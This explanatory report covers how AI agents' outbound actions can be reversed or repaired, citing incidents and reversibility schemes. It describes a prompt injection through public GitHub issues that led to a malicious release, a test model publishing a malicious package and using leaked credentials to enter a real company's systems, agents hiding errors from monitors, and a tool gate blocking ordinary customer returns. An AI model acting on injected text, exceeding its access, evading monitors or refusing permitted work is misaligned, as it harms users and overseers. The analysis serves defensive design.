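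In December 2025, Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, set up an automated workflow in which Claude sorted the problem reports that users posted on GitHub. Anyone could post a report, and Claude could run commands. Rizwan (2026) explains in the company's *Post-mortem* that a report could therefore contain instructions that Claude would carry out.

The sorting workflow had few permissions of its own, but it shared temporary storage with the workflow that published new versions of Cline's software every night and held the publishing credentials. A path therefore ran from a public text box, through the agent and the shared storage, to the company's release system and then to users' computers.

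The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness on 1 January 2026. Cline acted only after he made it public on 9 February. It then removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong one. On 17 February, someone used the credential that was still active to publish a changed version of Cline's command-line program, which also installed OpenClaw, the framework behind several agents described earlier. Cline released a corrected version and revoked the credential about eight hours later.

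Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* reports an estimate by the security company StepSecurity of roughly 4,000 downloads in those eight hours. Automated systems also download packages, so this isn't the number of people affected. Microsoft noticed only a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day. The harm was minor because OpenClaw is a legitimate program and Cline found that no one had altered the rest of the package. A harmful addition could have reached the same computers the same way.

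Cline knew about the problem eight days before the unauthorised release, but a credential the company believed it had revoked still worked. When comparing the speed of triggers and detection, D therefore ends when the correction works.

### A package that 15 real systems ran

In July 2026, Anthropic was testing how well Claude Mythos 5 could carry out a cyberattack on an invented company. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. A document in the exercise mentioned a Python package that didn't exist, and the model published a malicious package under that name, expecting the company's systems to install it.

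According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the package was publicly available for roughly an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One of them, a security company's scanner, exposed access credentials when it ran the package. The model, which hadn't known the company existed, used these credentials to get into more of its systems.

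In a follow-up that September, Anthropic wrote that all 15 systems, the first to react to the package, probably belonged to security vendors that automatically install new packages to check them for malware. When these systems began installing the package, the model treated them as scripted actors in the exercise. An agent may therefore see evidence that it has set off a cascade without realising that it has done so.

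The public registry that hosted the package removed it automatically. Hakan (2026) checked the registry's public records for *Edition 14*, a journalist's newsletter, and found that the registry had quarantined the package within 18 minutes. The records also show 19 downloads that day by pip, the standard installer for Python, compared with 778,243 for the popular package whose name it resembled. The 19 downloads are consistent with the figure of 15, which counts completed runs. The package seems to have spread so little mostly because it was obscure and the registry acted quickly. Anthropic began the review that uncovered the incident on 23 July, five days after the publication date in the registry's records.

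### What limits the spread?

The supplier can change only its own part of a chain. Some of the following measures belong on the sender's side and others on the receiver's, and a principal often depends on outsiders having installed them.

A rate limit caps how many actions a system may take in a given time. Reid and colleagues recommend rate limits for agents that can start further agents. A limit leaves more time to detect a mistake, but someone or something still has to check for it. The two booksellers changed their prices about once a day, slower than almost any limit would require, and the price still reached $23 million because nobody looked. A limit also doesn't help when a single message does the damage, as the false tweet did.

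#### Stopping when a number looks wrong

A circuit breaker stops a system when a measure such as a price, an order quantity or an error count passes a threshold. If bordeebook's program had refused to go above $500, a spiral that started at $134.97 would have ended on its sixth cycle. But the designer has to choose the threshold in advance. US stock exchanges pause all trading when the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, so a 1% fall in 2013 did not trigger a halt. A threshold low enough to catch that fall would interrupt trading on many ordinary days. The pump supplier has the same difficulty, because a limit of 500 pumps per order would let the mistaken order for 400 through, while a limit of 50 would block some genuine orders.

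Software can also look for mistakes that a fixed numerical limit would miss. *AgentForesight* (2026) presents a model that reads a group of agents' work and decides after each step whether to let them continue or raise an alarm. This could stop a chain before it reaches an outside system. The model can't judge steps in another company's software, and *AgentForesight* warns that agents might learn to hide decisive errors from such a monitor.

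A command to stop an agent also has to reach everything the agent has started. Reid and colleagues point out that when an operator shuts down a supervising agent, the agents it launched may keep running unnoticed. They suggest automatically shutting those agents down too, and giving every agent a time limit in case that fails.

#### Recognising repeats and automatic messages

If an agent restarts and sends an order again, duplicate detection can stop the second copy, as long as both copies carry the same reference. It does little against most cascades, because each step is new. Every price in the book spiral differed from the one before, and the order for motors wasn't a copy of the order for pumps.

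Labels that software can read give the receiving system more information about a message. Email has had a standard header for automatic messages since 2004, so that two out-of-office programs don't answer each other forever. A label could also count the automated steps since a person last made a decision, and the receiver could refuse any message with a count above three. Reid and colleagues propose recording who created each shared file and on what evidence, which would have exposed the empty contact list in AI Village.

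But labels work only if every system in the chain keeps them and acts on them. The manufacturer's planning software may drop the label when it writes its own order, which resets the count to zero. An attacker can leave the label out. A correctly labeled message can also have incorrect contents. For example, the mistaken reorder could carry an accurate label identifying it as an automatic message from a trusted customer.

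#### Trying the action somewhere harmless

A test endpoint is an address that accepts an action and replies as the real one would, without passing anything on. The supplier could send a week of reorders there to see what its agent asks for. The test wouldn't show the effects further down the chain, because the supplier can't include the motor maker's software. The address must also be isolated. Anthropic and its testing partner both thought the model's environment was closed, but neither had checked every route to the internet. If an agent's actions can reach real systems, telling it that nothing it does is real can make them more dangerous. Anthropic acknowledges that the model might have behaved differently if the instructions had said it had internet access.

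#### Making the receiver wait

Receivers can lengthen the trigger delay themselves. After attacks on two other packages, PyPI (2026), which runs the Python registry, advised developers to use lock files. A lock file lists the exact version of every package a program needs, with a checksum that reveals any change. Only the listed versions are installed until someone updates the list, so a new malicious release isn't picked up automatically. Lock files also delay urgent security fixes, and they wouldn't have helped the 15 systems that ran Anthropic's package if those systems were meant to install whatever was new.

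#### Putting a person at one link

A person who reads an order before the next program acts on it can notice problems that no rule anticipated. In the simple model, catching half of the mistaken actions at every link would reduce m from 0.9 to 0.45 and the expected total from 10 to about 1.8. If m starts at 1.2, the checks must catch more than one in six mistaken actions to keep the expected total finite.

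Few organisations would pay for a person at every link, and reviewers become less attentive as the volume grows. Reid and colleagues describe reviewers who come to trust automated output and approve requests by reflex. They recommend limiting how much each reviewer handles and adding known errors to the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch. A second agent is cheaper but may share the first one's blind spots, as in Anthropic's shop. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

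When only one person is available, where they check matters more than how many checks they make. An employee at the manufacturer who confirms every order above 100 pumps would stop the mistaken reorder before anyone bought a motor. An employee at the haulage company could stop only the truck, and would have no reason to, since the booking is sensible for 400 motors.

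## How much can a recall, a correction or a takedown repair?

Some mistakes will get past every check, and the supplier then has to repair what it can. Its options depend on whether the message is still on its own system, is unopened in the customer's inbox, or has been read and acted on.

### Before delivery: the hold window

Gmail lets users "undo" an email by waiting a few seconds before sending it, and cannot recall it afterwards, according to the University of Alaska's help page *Undo Send in Gmail*. A delay like this between the decision to send and the release of the message is a hold window. Google's *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds* gives the default as five seconds, and its *Send or unsend Gmail messages* lists the choices as 5, 10, 20 and 30 seconds.

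Cancelling a message within the undo window restores everything, because no outsider has received it and it becomes a draft again. The undo button disappears when the window closes.

Gmail's thirty-second undo window is long enough for a person who spots a missing attachment just after clicking "Send", but it does little for an agent that sends mail with nobody watching. Gmail also shows the words "Message sent" while the user can still cancel, so an agent that looks for that notice, as the one that thanked Rob Pike did, has no reason to check again. The University of Alaska warns that desktop and mobile applications may not offer the undo option, so an agent that sends mail some other way may have no chance to cancel unless its operator builds in a delay.

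An operator who does build in a delay before messages go out can make it longer. Ten minutes would give a second program time to compare the €408 quote with the last twenty quotes for the same pump. A customer who emailed for a price would hardly notice the delay, but one waiting in a chat window probably would.

### After delivery: recall in Outlook

When a sender recalls a message in Outlook, Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, deletes the copy in the recipient's mailbox, trying for up to 24 hours if the mailbox is unavailable. A table in Microsoft's *Cloud-based Message Recall in Exchange Online* (2023) gives an average success rate above 90%, compared with 40% for the older version (the accompanying text says about 50%). The older version worked only if the recipient had Outlook for Windows open, and it couldn't recall a message that the recipient had read.

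The 90% is Microsoft's own figure, apparently from its employees' use of the feature. It also seems to include deletions of messages that recipients had already read, and those recipients still know what the messages contained. The share of recalls that kept the contents from the recipient must be lower, and Microsoft doesn't publish it.

A recall also doesn't reach copies that the recipient forwarded by hand or through an inbox rule, according to Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall*. If the recipient's organisation is preserving the mailbox for a lawsuit, lawyers can still find the recalled message in it.

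Until this year, Microsoft's email recall worked only within one organisation, so it could not undo most outbound actions. In July 2026 Microsoft announced a version that works between organisations and planned to finish introducing it by early September. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Cross-Tenant Message Recall and Duplicate DDG Detection Enhance Exchange Online Messaging* (2026), the feature is off by default, so the receiving organisation has to switch it on and then add the sender's organisation to a list of those it trusts. Mail sent to Gmail or any other non-Microsoft service still cannot be recalled.

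A recall of the €408 email would therefore depend on choices the customer made beforehand. A long-standing business partner might have made them, but a new customer asking for a first quote almost certainly hasn't. An agent that sends mail through other software may also have to ask a person to start the recall, because Microsoft lists only versions of Outlook as ways to do it. An agent that checks the result could easily misread it, because Exchange's message log marks the recall request "Failed" whether or not the recall succeeded. The real result appears only in a more detailed record.

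Microsoft's *Exchange Online Message Recall Updates* (2024) gives a default time limit of 365 days for recalling a message, which administrators can change to anything from five minutes to ten years. But a recall can prevent a disclosure only if it happens before a person or software reads the message.

Recipients also don't learn of a recall unless an administrator has turned on notifications. This is a drawback when the message was an offer, because a withdrawal has to reach the customer. A buyer who wrote down €408 before the email vanished could still accept that price, so the supplier should send a correction even if the recall succeeds.

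### After reading: what a correction can change

Psychologists have studied corrections mostly with news stories. In a typical experiment, described in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, participants read an invented report about a waterworks that shut down after many fish died. The report first blames a company for dumping toxic chemicals, then says there is no evidence against it. Participants tend to go on blaming the company, which is called the continued influence effect.

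Misinformation has only a small influence, on average, after it is corrected. *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a remaining correlation of r = −0.05, where zero would mean that the correction had removed the effect completely. The remaining influence accounts for about a quarter of one percent of the variation in people's answers (r² = 0.0025). Corrections worked better when they formed a coherent account and came from the source of the original error. They worked less well after a delay, after the false claim had been repeated, or when people had attributed the claim to a credible source.

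Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, found that corrections had an average effect on people's beliefs of r = 0.35 across 65 tests. The effect was 0.48 for false claims that researchers had made up, but only 0.14 for real-world misinformation, and it was 0.18 in marketing.

#### A dispute over what "no effect" means

A 2023 meta-analysis found that corrections of scientific misinformation had an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations (d = 0.11), with a margin of error that included zero. This seemed to show that corrections don't work at all. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) objected in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that the average mixed two different quantities.

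Suppose readers rate their belief in a false claim on a ten-point scale. People who never saw the claim give it 2, people who saw it give it 6, and people who saw it and then a correction give it 4. The correction lowered belief by two points and left two points of the error in place. The 2023 analysis counted the remaining error as negative and averaged it with the correction effect, which gives zero here even though the correction removed half of the error.

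Chan and Albarracin (2025) defend their method in a reply to Butler and colleagues, because only 28% of the experiments had measured both quantities and combining them let the analysis use all the data. They also say they never claimed corrections had no effect, and they put the correction effect by itself at d = 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.50). Even this may be too high, because they found signs that researchers don't publish studies in which corrections failed. Both sides agree that corrections help but leave some of the error in place.

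#### From news readers to business mail

A wrong price is probably easier to correct than a false news story. A customer who was quoted €408 for a €480 pump has no political reason to believe the wrong price, and the correction comes from the same supplier that made the mistake, usually within hours. Walter and Tukachinsky's results suggest that all of this helps. An explanation should help too, so "our system swapped two digits, and the correct price is €480" is likely to work better than "please disregard our last email". But they also found that misinformation is harder to correct when it comes from a credible source, and a customer has good reason to trust a supplier's own quote.

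These experiments measure what people believe, though, so they don't cover purchasing software, which has no beliefs to correct. Belief is also only part of the supplier's problem, because a customer who fully accepts the correction may already have turned down a rival's offer.

Corrections also work only on false statements. If the agent truthfully revealed that the supplier would accept €430, the supplier could contradict it only by lying. Asking the customer to ignore the figure may even confirm that it matters.

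When an agent attacks a person, as MJ Rathbun attacked Scott Shambaugh, a retraction may repair most of the damage among people who read it. *Did he or didn't he?* reports three experiments in which one false negative claim strongly damaged readers' impression of a person. After a retraction, a small effect remained in one experiment and none in the other two. All the participants read the retraction, but many people who read an attack online never see one.

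### After exposure: replacing a leaked key

Programs often identify themselves to online services with a key, a long string of characters that works like a password. If an agent publishes a key, its owner can't make anyone forget it, but can revoke it so that it becomes useless, and then issue another. Leaked keys are therefore the easiest leaked secrets to deal with, provided the owner acts quickly.

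The security company Clutch planted working keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, on public sites to see how soon attackers would use them. According to Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024), attackers used the keys on GitHub and Docker Hub within minutes and those on PyPI and Pastebin within hours. On GitLab, Reddit and several other sites, they took one to five days. Attackers often acted before Amazon's alert reached the owner. Amazon restricts exposed keys automatically, but this blocks only some kinds of misuse.

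Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live* describes a similar test with decoy keys. The key on GitHub drew 43 attempts to use it in an hour, the one on GitLab drew two, and nobody tried the one on Bitbucket in 48 hours. Some attempts are not attacks. When the SANS Internet Storm Center ran its own test on GitHub, nearly all the attempts came from a single company.

Software can win this race. Truffle built an automatic check that revoked a GitHub access token 12 seconds after someone published it, while the company estimates that the first scanners arrive after about five minutes. People rarely do as well:

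| Who measured | Which keys | How many still worked later |
|---|---|---|
| Truffle Security | 22,000 found on GitLab and Bitbucket | 80.9% after six months |
| GitGuardian | Secrets found in public GitHub code in 2022 | 64% after four years |
| Demir and colleagues | 1,175 found on public websites | 74% two weeks after the researchers began warning owners |

The figures for GitHub come from GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*. GitGuardian and Truffle sell tools that find leaked secrets, so they benefit from alarming numbers. University researchers found the same problem, though they used Truffle's scanner. All three started with keys that still worked when they looked, so their figures leave out owners who had already replaced theirs.

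*Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) reports that two weeks after the first warnings, owners had taken half of the exposed keys off their websites but had revoked only about a quarter. Removing a key from a page doesn't disable it, so anyone with an older copy of the page can still use the key. Some owners may not have understood this, and others may have feared breaking a service that depended on the key. After about six months, 660 of the 1,175 keys still worked, and the number visible on websites had risen again, probably because owners had re-exposed some by accident.

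Truffle found the same partial repair in shared code. In a third of the affected projects, a developer had replaced the key in the current file, but the version history, which lets a team restore damaged files, still held the old one. A few developers deleted the whole project, which can make things worse because they may no longer be able to tell which key to revoke.

Revoking a leaked key prevents further use but doesn't undo what was already done with it. If an intruder used the key to copy a customer database in the first ten minutes after the leak, the owner still has to deal with the disclosure of that data.

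### Getting a privileged document back

US Federal Rule of Evidence 502(b) offers a legal repair when someone discloses a privileged document by mistake. The disclosure doesn't waive the privilege if three conditions hold, as set out in the University of Iowa's *Article V. Privileges (Rules 501-502)*:

1. The disclosure was inadvertent.
2. The holder of the privilege took reasonable steps to prevent it.
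3. The holder promptly took reasonable steps to correct it.

Under a related rule of procedure, the holder notifies the recipient of the privilege claim and asks them to return, set aside or destroy the document, as Everlaw's *Federal Rule of Evidence 502* explains. No fixed deadline applies, but the law firm Foley & Lardner notes that courts expect the holder to act promptly after discovering the mistake.

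Rule 502(b) covers only disclosures made in a federal proceeding or to a federal office or agency. If the pump supplier's agent attaches a lawyer's memo to a quote for a customer, the rule doesn't apply, and the supplier has to rely on other law. Even when the rule applies, protection isn't automatic. In *US v. McDermott*, a party named Arena invoked the rule and lost because it hadn't shown that it had kept its privilege.

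The second condition could be hard to meet for anyone who uses agents. Foley & Lardner lists the evidence that courts consider, including how many lawyers reviewed the documents, for how long, and with what software. A principal who let an agent send legal files without any check would have little such evidence.

Even when the rule applies, the opposing lawyer has still read the document.

### Takedowns and breach notices

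Taking down a public post can prevent only future readings. Search engines and web archives may already have saved the page, and readers can take screenshots. Even the site that hosts the material may keep it. Truffle found that after developers rewrote a project's history to remove a secret, the hosting platform still showed the old version to anyone who had its identifier. OpenAI closed its model's unwanted GitHub submission quickly, but by then other entrants were using the method.

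A takedown is still worth doing for a false accusation, because fewer people will see the accusation and might believe it. It helps much less with a trade secret, since one competitor with a copy may be enough to do the damage. Removal can also destroy evidence the victim needs, which is why Shambaugh asked GitHub to preserve the agent's account.

If an agent emails someone's diagnosis to the wrong address, European law treats this as a personal data breach. Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as adopted in 2016, requires the responsible organisation to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Article 34 requires the organisation to tell the affected people without undue delay if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. The 72 hours begin only when the organisation becomes aware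 of the breach.

A notice gives people a chance to protect themselves, for example by changing a password or watching their bank account, but it doesn't retrieve the information. A patient who learns that an employer has seen their diagnosis can do much less, though they can at least prepare for the conversation or complain. Under Article 34, an organisation doesn't have to tell people if it has since taken steps that make the high risk unlikely to materialise, which gives it a reason to repair the problem quickly.

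### Which outbound actions are compensable, and until when?

Waghmare and Sufi's test for compensation requires the principal to accept whatever difference remains. For outbound actions, a fairer test also asks whether the affected outsider could reasonably be expected to accept it. Most repairs then come with a deadline:

| Outbound action | Repair | Deadline | What remains in the best case |
|---|---|---|---|
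| A wrong price or date in an email | A correction | Before the recipient or their software acts on it | The recipient knows the old figure |
| A promised phone call that nobody has scheduled | A person makes the call | The promised time | Nothing |
| An overcharge | A refund | Before the customer needs the money | Some days without it |
| A published key | Revocation | Before the first use, which may be minutes away | A useless string of characters |
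| A false public claim about someone | A correction and a takedown | Before the first reader believes it | Readers who never see the correction |
| A true secret, such as a diagnosis | None | The end of the hold window | Someone knows it |

The wrong price, the missed call, the overcharge and the published key are compensable, but only until their deadlines. After that, the principal may still owe money, and a business that lost €500 on pumps may find money an adequate substitute. A false public claim is at best partly compensable, because the principal can't find everyone who read it. A true secret isn't compensable once the wrong person has read it, even if that person agrees to keep quiet.

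The principal usually can't tell how long it has to correct a message before the recipient acts on it. Customers don't announce that they are about to turn down a rival's offer, and purchasing programs place orders without warning. Labeling an action compensable in advance therefore means guessing how fast the recipient will react. A guess of several hours may be reasonable for a small firm where one person reads the mail, but it will be too long if the firm connects its inbox to an AI agent.

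## How do current autonomy tiers classify sending, disclosing and promising?

A principal has to assign a tier before the agent runs, without knowing how soon a customer will read an email or what they will do next. Published schemes handle this uncertainty differently, so the same email can count as irreversible in one scheme and repairable in another.

### Five classes and a rule for delivery

Waghmare and Sufi built a scheme called Reversibility Classes around their three requirements for restoration. It gives every tool call one of five classes, and every class a default rule:

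| Class | Meaning | Default rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | The principal can put the recorded earlier state back, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to a result the principal accepts, at a limited and knowable cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
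| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a human, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | The call discloses something, destroys it for good, or has another effect that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act alone |

A call with several effects gets the class of its most serious effect, and a tool that the software doesn't recognise gets R4. An operator may lower any class for its own systems except that of a disclosure, if it records a reason.

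In practice, the five rules become two. Waghmare and Sufi's software refers anything in R2, R3 or R4 to a person, and leaves R0 and R1 to whatever rules the agent's application already has. "Never act alone" then works like "ask each time", because a person may still authorise an R4 action.

Intentionally delivering content to an outsider is R4, even if the sender can later delete the stored message. The tier doesn't depend on what the message contains, so an email confirming a lunch and one revealing a diagnosis both need approval.

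When a call triggers a notification only incidentally, the scheme classifies the call by whether the underlying change can be reversed. Suppose the supplier's agent changes a delivery date in an order system, which automatically emails the customer. If the supplier can change the date back, the call may get a low class. If the agent types the same date into an email, the call is R4, even though the customer learns the same thing. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that a reviewer who counts every notification would assign higher classes, and that the boundary needs clearer guidance.

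### A registry of 536 tools, and one reviewer

Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help classify 536 tools under the scheme. The tools come from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools. They put 333 tools in R0, 115 in R4 and 88 in the three classes between. More than half of the 203 tools that have any effect are therefore in R4. The labels are drafts, and the counts show which tools exist, not how often agents use them.

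Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. Of these ratings, 75 matched the draft label, 67 were higher and six were lower. The changes were largest in R1, the only class that lets an agent change something without asking. Of the 31 tools with a draft label of R1, only one kept it, and the other 30 moved to classes that require approval. By contrast, 30 of the 34 R4 tools in the sample kept their label.

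This suggests that the first draft overstated how easily actions could be undone, but the evidence is weak. The work is a preprint, and one of its two authors, Sufi, was the only reviewer. For 139 of the 148 ratings, Sufi approved an AI system's proposals in batches, and some of them contained mistakes. The sample also included every R1 and R2 tool, so 67 out of 148 isn't an estimate for the whole registry. Some differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it, which an operator would have to settle for its own tools.

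### Is a sent email irreversible or compensable?

Zhai and colleagues classify actions as idempotent (the action changes nothing), reversible, compensable or irreversible. They list a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction, and a settled payment as irreversible.

Both schemes have a compensable class, but they differ on who has to be satisfied with the repair. Zhai and colleagues accept a compensation if it leaves the world in a state that fits the user's new instructions. Suppose a user tells an agent to invite a guest to dinner at seven, then changes the time to eight. By their standard, the agent adapts successfully if it sends a second email with the new time. This assumes the guest reads that email in time and hasn't already booked a babysitter for seven. Their experiments used simulated tools, so no real recipient had to read a correction.

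Waghmare and Sufi assume that the recipient knows the contents once the message is delivered, and that no later message can change this. The assumption is safe for a secret but too strict for the dinner guest, because once the time is corrected, it hardly matters that they had expected to eat at seven.

The choice of class also affects how quickly an agent can correct a mistake. In the system that Zhai and colleagues tested, the agent carries out the compensation itself as soon as the instructions change. Under the R4 rule, a correction counts as another delivery to an outsider, so the agent must wait for a person to approve it while the customer may be about to act on the wrong price. An operator that treats every email as R4 therefore needs someone who can approve corrections quickly.

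### Looking for a way back before acting

Instead of giving each tool a fixed class, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, compute a score from the steps that would reverse a proposed call. A person who knows the tools first writes down how each one can be reversed, using five relations:

| Relation | Score for the step |
|---|---|
| Another tool is its exact inverse | w |
| It is reversible while some condition holds | w if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
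| Another tool compensates for it at a loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| It uses something up for good | 0 |
| It has an effect outside the system | 0 |

Here w, a number between 0 and 1, is that person's confidence in the entry. The software looks for a sequence of steps that would reverse the call, and the whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step:

φ = min(φ₁, φ₂, …, φₙ)

The agent is not allowed to make the call if φ is below 0.80 or if the software finds no complete sequence. Suppose w is 0.95 for cancelling a booking and the cancellation fee counts as a 10% loss. Then φ is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, so the agent may book. With a 20% loss, φ would be 0.76 and the agent would have to refuse. If making the booking also counts as an outside effect, φ is 0 whatever the fee.

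Kang and colleagues tested this on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company, with six models in each. Average task reward rose in eight of the 18 combinations. Four of the six models did better at the airline, but most did worse at the shop, where the software treated returns and exchanges as outside effects. With gpt-oss-120B, the software blocked 150 attempts to return delivered items and 103 to exchange them, and the average reward fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Returning an item is a normal customer request, but nobody labelled the blocked calls as harmful or authorised, so the test can't show how many of the refusals were right.

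The airline gains may also have little to do with the search for an inverse. In a separate comparison using the smaller of the two Qwen models tested, the full method raised the reward by 0.080. A version that recognised only exact inverses found none at the airline and so refused nearly every change. It still raised the reward by 0.087. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that their method works better than simply refusing more changes. They also describe the inverse sequence as a hypothesis, because the software never runs it to check that recovery works.

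Scoring every outside effect as 0 gives the same result for email as R4. The shop results show the problems this can cause when the outsider asked for the action.

### Security principles and company guidance

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) proposes a security design that saves the system's state before a destructive action so that it can roll the action back. A separate mechanism labels data by sensitivity and keeps track of the labels as the agent works. Both mechanisms matter because restoring a saved state does not undo a disclosure.

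AWS's guidance for companies building agents on its cloud, *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, has three tiers. The agent takes low-risk, reversible actions alone. It takes medium-risk actions with the operator's knowledge, and a person must approve any action that is high-risk or irreversible. AWS doesn't assign messages to a tier. A routine email is low-risk but irreversible, so under a literal reading a person must approve it. A company that trusts follow-up corrections to fix mistakes might instead choose the middle tier, where the agent sends the email and the operator gets a notice. If the notice arrives after the email has gone out, the operator can't stop the email but can start the correction sooner.

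### What a tool's own hints leave out

MCP lets the maker of a tool attach hints about what the tool does. Three of them state whether it only reads, whether it is destructive, and whether it is "open-world", meaning that it deals with things outside a closed system. The MCP specification warns applications not to trust these hints unless they trust the source. Waghmare and Sufi translate trusted hints into their classes in this order:

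1. A read-only tool is R0.
2. Any other open-world tool is R4.
3. A remaining tool is R3 if it is destructive and R1 if it isn't.

No combination of hints produces R2. No hint specifies which action would reverse a call, what that action would cost, who has the authority to take it, or how long it stays possible. For example, a hotel booking that the principal can cancel for free until Friday looks the same as a sent email, because both tools are open-world and neither is read-only.

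Waghmare and Sufi could compare the hints with their own labels for 481 tools. The class differed for 118 of them, and for 61 the difference decided whether a person had to approve the call. Only the hints required approval in 41 of these cases, and only the registry did in the other 20. The registry labels 14 of those 20 tools irreversible, and ten of the 14 had a read-only hint. The registry's labels are drafts, so some of the hints may be right. But an operator who relies on either source alone could give an agent more freedom than intended.

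The registry puts its tool for fetching web pages in R0, even though fetching a page can disclose private text. Waghmare and Sufi handle this by tracking the session. Once the agent has read data, any tool that can send information out becomes R4, unless the operator has approved every destination in advance. A web search is then R0 at the start of a task and R4 after the agent has opened the supplier's price limits, a change that a fixed label on the search tool couldn't reflect.

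### Promises have no class of their own

An agent uses the same email tool to thank a customer and to offer ten pumps at €408. Neither Waghmare and Sufi nor Zhai and colleagues have a separate class for commitments, so each scheme puts both emails in the same class. Under R4, a person checks the offer, but only because it goes to an outsider. If emails are classed as compensable, the agent can withdraw the offer with a second email, but usually only until the customer accepts. An accepted offer fits the description of R3 quite well, because the agent needs the customer's agreement to cancel it, but the rule about delivery still puts the email in R4.

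Waghmare and Sufi let a call's class depend on its details, so a simple database query can have a lower class than a command that changes the data. Emails are harder to classify this way because a promise may be half a sentence in the body, with no separate field to mark it. A business could give its agent a tool for making offers, with its own class and a price field, but the agent could still write a price in an ordinary email.

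The classes are also based on the assumption that a tool call succeeds as requested. An email that promises a phone call tomorrow has succeeded once the customer receives it, even if nobody ever calls. A principal therefore can't tell from an action's reversibility whether the agent can keep its promise.

### Where the 0.8% figure comes from

Anthropic's estimate that only 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible is based on Claude's judgment of individual calls. Claude could see the operator's instructions and the conversation before each call, but not what happened next, because Anthropic can't reliably link separate requests from a customer's agent into one session. For privacy reasons, researchers also couldn't read the underlying data to check Claude's labels, though they validated the method on internal data where they could.

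Because this figure is so low, small classification errors could more than double it. If 1% of the calls that Claude considered reversible were irreversible, the sample would contain about 9,900 more irreversible calls, and their share would rise from 0.8% to 1.8%.

Some effects are also invisible at the moment of the call, however good the classifier is:

- **Delayed sending.** The agent saves a message in a queue, and another program sends it the next morning. The agent's call looks like saving a draft.
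- **An undo that expires.** The agent moves a file to a trash folder that empties after 30 days. Anyone can restore the file on the first day and nobody can on the thirty-first.
- **Disclosure in pieces.** Each search looks harmless, but together they reveal a plan, as in the example of the supplier's new pump.
- **Later reliance.** The agent marks a pump as in stock on a public page. The supplier can easily change the entry, but not after a customer has turned down another seller because of it.

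In the registry, 21.5% of tools are R4, about 27 times the share of calls that Claude classified as irreversible. The two shares can differ this much because an agent may have an email tool and use it once a day while it reads files thousands of times.

Zhai and colleagues also count tools. Their reversibility ratio is the share of an agent's tools that are idempotent or reversible:

ρ = (idempotent tools + reversible tools) / all tools

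An agent with eight tools for reading and editing files, one for email and one for payments has ρ = 0.8, whether email is compensable or irreversible, because the ratio treats both kinds of tool alike. Zhai and colleagues infer that at least (1 − ρ) × n of the agent's next n actions should cause an unavoidable loss if the user changes the plan, or 20 in every 100 here. That holds only if the agent uses the email and payment tools for at least a fifth of its actions. The number would be far lower for an agent that mostly edits files and far higher for one that answers customers all day.

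Anthropic's data also suggest that some operators don't wait for approval of routine messages. In one group of calls, agents automatically sent meeting reminders to participants. On scales from 1 to 10, Claude gave this group an average of 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk. Under the R4 rule, each reminder to someone outside the organisation would need a person's approval.

### Can the label change what the agent does?

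An approval gate and the model both use a tool's description, and the model may take more risks if the tool's actions are described as reversible.

In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests that could refer to more than one record. For example, a user asks the agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, but there are two reservations under that name. The agent should look at both or ask which one the user means. In the main experiment, the cancellation tool's description warned that the action was permanent. The researchers also tested 13 older agents with a description promising that the user could undo the action at any time, and they added a tool for doing so.

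When the request first named another record that was unambiguous, four agents' rates of acting rose by 21 to 44 percentage points. When the search tool's description warned that it returned only the first match, three agents' rates rose by 29 to 38 points.

Zhao and colleagues consider it acceptable for an agent to act on a doubtful match if it tells the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone. The agents rarely told the user. In a third version, the search results showed only one reservation but gave the total as two. Of the 12 agents that acted in this version, 11 mentioned the other match in at most half of the runs in which they acted. A user who doesn't know about the other reservation has no reason to use the undo tool.

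The label was accurate in this experiment and was added together with the undo tool, so the results don't isolate the effect of the wording. The newest models didn't take this part of the test. In the main experiment, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra never acted when the search listed or counted a second match, so they may be less easily swayed. Still, if an operator wrongly describes an email tool as reversible because Outlook has a recall command, the gate may let more emails through, and the agent may also send more emails that it should have asked about first.

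A missing warning might also make agents more likely to act. Zhao and colleagues asked 36 older agents to email a record's details to a third party, with no warning in the tool's description that this was permanent. The agents could see both matching records. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite sent one of them in 95% of runs, but acted in only 15% when the task was an action marked as permanent, such as a cancellation. Of the 36 agents, 31 were more likely to send a possibly wrong record than to take the permanent action. The task changed along with the warning, so the agents may instead have treated an email as less serious than a cancellation.

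## Should a person approve every outbound message by default?

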